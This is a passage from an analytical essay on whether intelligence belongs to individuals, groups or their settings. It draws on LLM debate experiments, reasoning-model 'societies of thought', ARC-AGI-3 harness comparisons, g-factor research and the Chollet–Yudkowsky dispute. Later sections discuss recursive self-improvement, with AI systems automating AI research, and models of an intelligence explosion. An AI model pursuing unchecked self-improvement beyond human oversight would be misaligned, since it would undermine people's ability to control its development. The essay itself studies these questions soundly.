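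A better test of whether the ability belongs to individuals or to groups would have each person work in several groups and each group do several tasks. If groups improved whenever a particular person joined, whoever else was in them, we would have reason to attribute the ability to that person. If one combination of people kept doing better than their records in other groups predicted, on new tasks as well as old ones, we would have reason to attribute it to the group. Woolley and colleagues put each person in only one group, so their data can't separate these two possibilities.

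### Copies of one language model

An experimenter can make all the members of an artificial group identical, which avoids one difficulty of research on people. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of getting an answer from each of four small language models: a single answer, a majority vote among several copies, and a debate in which the copies read one another's answers and then answer again. They also tested their own method, in which another copy selects the answers that disagree most. The debaters see only those answers, along with the latest majority vote and a measure of how uncertain each answer is.

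The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six sets of questions, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judging which answers people prefer.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 58.3 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
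| Llama3.1-8B | 63.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Several copies did better than one in every case, but voting alone produced most of the improvement, about 10 percentage points on average. Ordinary debate did slightly worse than voting overall. Copies that vote don't exchange information, so one model would get the same benefit by answering the question several times and keeping its most common answer. Most of the improvement therefore comes from more computation rather than interaction.

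Selective debate beat voting by about 3 points on average. This gain is a better candidate for an effect of organisation, because the members are the same and only the messages they receive have changed. However, selective debate also needs extra answers and an extra copy to choose among them. To show that the organisation itself helps, researchers would have to compare selective debate with a single model given the same amount of computation, for instance by letting that model reason for longer or vote over more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate didn't always beat one model that reasoned well.

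They also explain mathematically why adding copies soon stops helping. If N answers are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is as good as averaging this number of independent answers:

N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, five copies are worth 1.7 independent answers, and fifty are still worth slightly less than two. When ρ is 0.1, five copies are worth 3.6. The formula assumes that the answers aren't all wrong in the same direction, which is doubtful for copies of one model. But it does show that a group's accuracy depends on how much its members' errors differ, which is a property no member has alone. For example, a ship's crew benefits when two sailors take bearings from opposite sides of the deck, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

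Legg and Hutter's measure ignores efficiency, so a score on it wouldn't separate the effects of organisation from those of computation. Copies that did better only by computing more would still count as more intelligent.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues) objects to calling many of these arrangements multi-agent systems. It argues that many only combine answers, as a vote does, and that in others a programmer scripts the cooperation. Developers also train language models to respond to users, not to negotiate with other agents. Researchers who report that a group of models has developed new behaviour usually rely on anecdotes, without a definition of new behaviour or a test that could prove them wrong, so it is hard to tell coordination apart from what one capable model would have done anyway. A group of models could still have an ability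 of its own, but these criticisms show that little of the existing work tests for one.

### Voices in one chain of reasoning

Some researchers have looked for a group inside a single model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these models do better partly because their reasoning resembles a conversation between people who disagree. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas rely on this work.

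Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted conversational behaviours in the reasoning, such as asking and answering a question, changing perspective, or reconciling two views. They compared the models on the same problems and adjusted for length, since longer texts have more room for these behaviours. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was still 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer than its ordinary counterpart's, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger. Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

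In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." Its reasoning included a proposed version, an objection that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original, and a comparison of "cast" with "hurled". Gemini identified seven perspectives in this text, including one for generating ideas and one for checking whether the meaning had changed.

Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could recognise separate speakers by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. This is good evidence that Gemini can tell real speakers apart. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would find several people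 in the notes of one person arguing with himself.

Kim and colleagues also changed a model's internal activity to see whether conversation improves its answers. They used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player must reach a target using given numbers. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of activity that occurs with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. Strengthening this pattern raised the share of 1,024 puzzles that the model solved from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing the activity in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

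The experiment shows that this pattern affects the model's reasoning, but it gives less support to the idea that conversation in general does. When Kim and colleagues strengthened random conversational patterns instead, accuracy rose only about 4 points more than with random non-conversational ones. Much of the larger gain from this pattern may come from something specific to surprise. A person who writes "Oh!" halfway through a calculation has often just noticed a mistake, and the altered model checked its results and abandoned failed attempts more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that these habits account for only part of the improvement, but their estimate depends on how well a language model can count them.

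In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown by rewarding it for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for using the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 training steps. Questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common, although the reward did not favour them. By step 120, the reasoning seemed to have two voices and used the word "we". But it rarely reconciled their views, so the voices were more like competitors than a team.

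Before the training with rewards, they also trained some models on examples written as dialogues and others on correct solutions written as monologues. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, against 28 per cent for the one trained on monologues. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. But a Qwen model trained with rewards alone eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so the dialogues sped up Qwen's learning without raising the level it finally reached.

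Another difference is that the monologues went straight to the answer, whereas people in a dialogue propose things, make mistakes and correct one another. A fairer comparison would include monologues in which one speaker tries an idea, sees that it fails and tries another. If models learned as quickly from these as from dialogues, the benefit would come from self-correction and wouldn't require a second speaker.

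Even if dialogue does help, a single reasoner can produce a text with several voices, as a novelist does when writing a convincing quarrel. In a crew, the plotter can't see the landmark and the sailor at the alidade can't see the chart, so each depends on what the other reports. The voices in a model's reasoning, however, all come from the same network, which has access to everything written in any of them. Disagreement between them can still be useful, but it can't add information that the network didn't already have. Kim and colleagues say they take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

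Neither answer would show that intelligence belongs to groups rather than individuals. Even if the voices are separate reasoners, they are parts of one model, as the simple processes in Minsky's theory are parts of one mind, and the model as a whole solves the puzzle. The evidence for a group ability is stronger where the members are separate and how they work together predicts success better than their individual skills do, as Riedl and colleagues report for people. Independent researchers still need to confirm that finding with other tests. Selective debate among models is weaker evidence until someone compares it with a single model given the same amount of computation. Bates and Gupta's results suggest instead that a group's success depends on its members' individual skills, and one model can produce the gains from majority voting through repeated attempts alone.

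## How much ability an individual carries from one setting to another

A sailor who changes ships keeps some of his skill and loses the part that depended on his old crew, charts and routine. His next captain needs to know how much skill he brings. Some evidence suggests that people and machines do much worse when their surroundings change, and other evidence suggests that those who do best on one test usually do well on the next.

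### Explorers who starved where others lived

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships to find a route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had long lived there, building snow houses and harpooning seals at their breathing holes. Half a century later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel in the cold, and survived.

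Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in 1861 on their way back from crossing Australia. The Yandruwandha, who lived along Cooper Creek, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then tried to prepare nardoo themselves but left out steps that make it safe. The plant contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, so they grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a rescue party found him more than two months later.

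These cases show that competence in one place can be nearly useless in another. But Franklin's men and the Netsilik were on the same island, so they differed in their knowledge and equipment. Each Netsilik hunter carried much of that knowledge in his own head, though he had learned it from others, so the comparison supports only the causal claim. Franklin's party was also much larger than a Netsilik camp, and the island might not have had enough food for it no matter how well the men hunted.

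King's case is closer to an experiment, because the same man was starving with one group and survived with another. But he survived largely because other people fed him, so his survival is little evidence of his own ability. Amundsen's case shows that a newcomer with good teachers can learn a local skill in a year or two, so an early failure may reflect inexperience rather than a lasting lack of ability.

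### Children and apes

Henrich's evidence that people depend on learning from one another includes a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests of space, quantities and causes, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. On tests of learning from a demonstration, communicating and understanding what others intend, the children got about 74 per cent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent.

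If children had more of every ability, they should have been ahead on both kinds of test. The results suggest instead that their advantage at that age is mainly in dealing with other people, including learning from them. Adults' much greater skill with tools and numbers could then come partly from years of using that advantage, though the brain also grows a lot after that age.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that humans had tested all three species, so only the children were learning from members of their own species. If chimpanzees learn better from other chimpanzees, the social tests underestimated them. Even a study designed to compare abilities can therefore mislead if the setting suits one group better.

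### One model with two harnesses

AI researchers can keep a model the same and change only what surrounds it. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Players score higher by using fewer actions. A language model needs a harness to play. The harness is the software that runs the model, passes it each new screen and manages its context, the text it can take into account at one time.

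In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses with the same model. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it had written. The other harness preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for the model. The table gives the scores at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

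| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Going from low to maximum effort added about 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in OpenAI's, where the score was already close to 100.

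OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent after two changes. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off.

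How we describe these results depends on what we count as part of the agent. If Astra's past reasoning is part of its memory, testing it with the standard harness is like testing a person who has to forget every thought between moves and rely on notes. The higher score would then be a fairer measure of Astra's own ability. If the software that preserves the reasoning is a tool, the higher score measures what Astra and the tool can do together. In a further test, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. ARC Prize describes that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

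The model matters too. Astra without OpenAI's features scored 62.7 per cent, while Sol with them scored 38.3. These scores come from different sets of games, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but the features weren't enough to make Sol match Astra's performance. The Next Web reports that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the harness, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

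### Scores that rise together

The general factor in human test scores is evidence that people carry ability between tasks. In *Just One g*, Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) gave 436 adults three sets of tests that different psychologists had designed. The three general factors correlated at 0.99 or more, so people ranked almost the same whichever set was used. If each set had produced its own general factor, the factor would have reflected the tests more than the people.

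The factor also predicts results outside the testing room. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between the general factor in their mental tests at 11 and a general factor in their national examination results at 16. The relationship with success at work is weaker. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), by Paul Sackett and colleagues, puts the correlation between mental tests and job performance at 0.31, well below an influential earlier estimate of 0.51. A correlation of 0.31 is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in performance.

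AI models' scores show a similar pattern. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors described the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. The three factors were reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting text.

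The research organisation Epoch AI uses the tendency of scores to rise together to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anson Ho and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimate a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

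A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one twenty points above it should score 88 per cent. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' results connect the benchmarks. But it assumes that there is only one kind of capability, so a model's place on the index isn't separate evidence for that assumption.

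Models' scores would also rise together because newer models are usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, all of which improve many skills at once. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. A correlation among pupils of the same age would need a different explanation. Likewise, a general factor found among models of similar age and size would be better evidence that an individual model has a general ability than a general factor found among models released over several years.

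*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we shouldn't assume an AI is broadly capable because it does very well on one type of task, such as an IQ test, or that it lacks outstanding general intelligence because it fails at something obvious. This is a good reason not to extend an index to tasks unlike those in it, but the index can still be useful for the tasks whose scores rise together.

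### Stable rankings and changing scores

These findings seem to conflict only if we treat a person's score and a person's rank as the same thing. Suppose three navigators each fix their position many times in three settings, and an examiner records the percentage of accurate fixes:

| Navigator | Full bridge team | Small boat with a chart | Open boat without instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
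| B | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 10 |

Every navigator scores 60 points lower in the open boat than on the bridge, while the best and worst navigators are only 20 points apart in any one setting. The setting accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the table. Yet A comes first in every setting, and scores in any two settings correlate perfectly, because changing everyone's score by the same amount doesn't affect a correlation. Barack and Jaegle are right that performance generally changes with the setting, but a captain could still choose the best of these navigators by testing them in just one setting.

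Now suppose that C grew up fishing from open boats and scores 50 in one. He is last on the bridge and first in the open boat, so no single ranking holds in both settings. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the setting depends on the person. In a real case, Franklin's officers were better than the Netsilik hunters at sailing a warship but worse at living on the ice.

Studies of the general factor don't rule out such reversals. The English children in Deary's study went to broadly similar schools and took the same examinations, so the study shows that rankings are fairly stable across that range of settings, not who would learn fastest on King William Island. The explorers' deaths also don't show that mental tests fail to predict success in English schools. How much ability a person carries from one setting to another therefore depends on how different the settings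 are and whether there is time to learn.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

Whether abilities depend on their setting also matters to a dispute about the future of AI. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each AI designs a better one, so that machines soon far surpass people. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that this can't happen, because intelligence is situational and most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

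Chollet pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He expected countless people across civilisation to create superhuman AI together, and he thought such an AI could not build its successor alone, just as one person could not build an AI alone. He also held that improving one part of a system turns the other parts into bottlenecks. Science, for example, has many more researchers and better tools than a century ago, but in his view it advances at about the same rate.

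Yudkowsky replied that some of Chollet's arguments, such as those about people with high IQs and about individuals being parts of a larger system, would also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees live in the same physical world and are also parts of a larger system, but only humans have walked on the Moon. He added that we can't infer the limits of intelligence from the differences between people, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and none is a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than another. He answered Chollet's argument about bottlenecks by saying that intelligent agents often find ways around them, which is why the world economy has kept growing.

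Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows that a difference between individuals can have enormous effects. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn engineering, even with books and teachers available. But early humans, with brains much like ours, didn't build rockets either. Herrmann and colleagues' results suggest that much of our advantage may come from being able to learn what others have discovered, which would explain the delay, since people needed many generations to discover enough. Reaching the Moon therefore took both human brains and an accumulated culture, which supports part of what each writer says.

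An AI might not need to wait for a culture to develop, because developers can train it on much of what people have already written. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has achieved. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer and gets a clear result from each one. Testing an idea in AI research requires training models, which takes time and expensive chips.

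Even if Chollet is right that intelligence belongs to the larger system, his conclusion that an intelligence explosion is implausible doesn't follow. A company with its staff, AI models and data centres is also a larger system, and attributing intelligence to the whole company doesn't limit how fast it could improve. Yudkowsky says that it matters little whether we imagine one agent or a hundred, as long as they pursue goals coherently. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* also rejects the idea of a single mind but still expects a social intelligence explosion. The dispute therefore depends less on what has the intelligence than on how much a better AI speeds up research when everything else stays the same.

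### AI systems that help to build AI

AI companies now use their models in the research that produces the next models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its research AI performs, on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without humans. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any given time.

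The rise is steep, but Anthropic assessed itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks but people still have to do the slowest ones, progress may hardly speed up.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a bottleneck. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, progress came to depend on how fast people could review it. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI writes it ten times faster, the total falls from 5 days to 1.4, so the work goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the work could go only five times faster unless review also sped up.

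This is the kind of limit Chollet had in mind, but a bottleneck needn't be permanent, because AI might also learn to review code. Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be fifty times faster. By the same arithmetic, a fiftyfold gain would require that only about 2 per cent of the work stay at its old speed. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the share staying at its old speed is much larger at present.

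Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They follow a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Algorithms count as better if they need less computing power to train a model to the same level. The loop sustains an acceleration if

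r × s × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort rises by s per cent when capability rises by 1 per cent, and capability rises by c per cent when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. So s must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. On their scale, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is about 0.6, so AI contributes to progress, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

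This result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, r would be 0.5 and the threshold about 31 per cent.

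The estimate of 9 per cent is uncertain too, because it relies on engineers' self-reports. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the staff's work sped up by closer to 1.55 times. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic doesn't yet believe its research is going twice as fast as it would without AI. These figures measure somewhat different things. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

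An acceleration might also stay within one kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could become very good at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly while improving less at others. AI could also use up the easy gains, so that progress speeds up for a while and then slows down. Software that already runs at half the speed its hardware allows, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

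Chollet's bottlenecks are therefore real, but they don't show that an explosion is impossible. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth became explosive within six years if AI fully automated software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation spread fast enough. The result depends on these assumptions, which may not come true. Two members of Cunningham's group write in a research note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that none of the possible bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it.

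Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about what is possible, since Chollet gives no reason why the feedback must always be too weak. The evidence so far is closer to Chollet's description. People, AI agents and data centres improve AI together, and the slowest part limits the pace. But Chollet also expected that better AI would not change this process qualitatively. That expectation looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2017 if the feedback is already at about 60 per cent of the required strength and rising, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest.

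### Testing agents and settings together

To find out how much ability an agent carries with it, an experimenter has to test several agents in each of several settings. For agent a in setting s, we can write the score as

Y(a,s) = m + A(a) + S(s) + I(a,s) + error

The average score over all agents and settings is m. A(a) is how far the agent is above or below that average across the settings, and S(s) is how much easier or harder than average the setting is across the agents. I(a,s) is the interaction, the effect specific to that agent in that setting. Each agent has to repeat the test in each setting, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell an interaction from luck.

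ARC Prize could do this by running Astra and Sol on the same private games with both harnesses. Suppose Sol scored 20 per cent with one harness and 40 with the other, and Astra scored 50 and 70. Each model would gain 20 points from the better harness, and Astra would be 30 points ahead with either one, so there would be no interaction between model and harness. If Astra scored 90 instead of 70, it would gain 40 points where Sol gained 20, and the experimenter would have to attribute the extra 20 points to the combination of model and harness. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. If Sol went from 20 to 40 and Astra from 40 to 80, their gains would differ in points, but both scores would have doubled.

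To test this in people, a navy could randomly assign navigators to a series of ships with different crews and instruments, testing them on arrival at each ship and again after a few weeks aboard. A navigator who does badly at first but well later could still navigate and only needed to get used to the equipment. The navy should include some very different vessels too. If all the ships were nearly alike, almost all the variation in scores would come from the navigators, and the navy couldn't tell from the results how well they would navigate in open boats.

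The same design would test Chollet's claim about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and call for randomised trials of what extra capability adds. A company could combine the two by giving some teams an older model and others a newer one, and giving half of each group twice the usual computing power for experiments. Suppose that after a month the teams with the usual computing power had improved training efficiency by 10 per cent with the older model and 12 per cent with the newer one, while the teams with double had improved it by 15 per cent and 30 per cent. A company that couldn't buy more chips would then gain little from the newer model. If the newer model instead gave a 25 per cent improvement with the usual computing power, most of the improvement would come from the model,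 and a shortage of chips would do much less to slow an acceleration.
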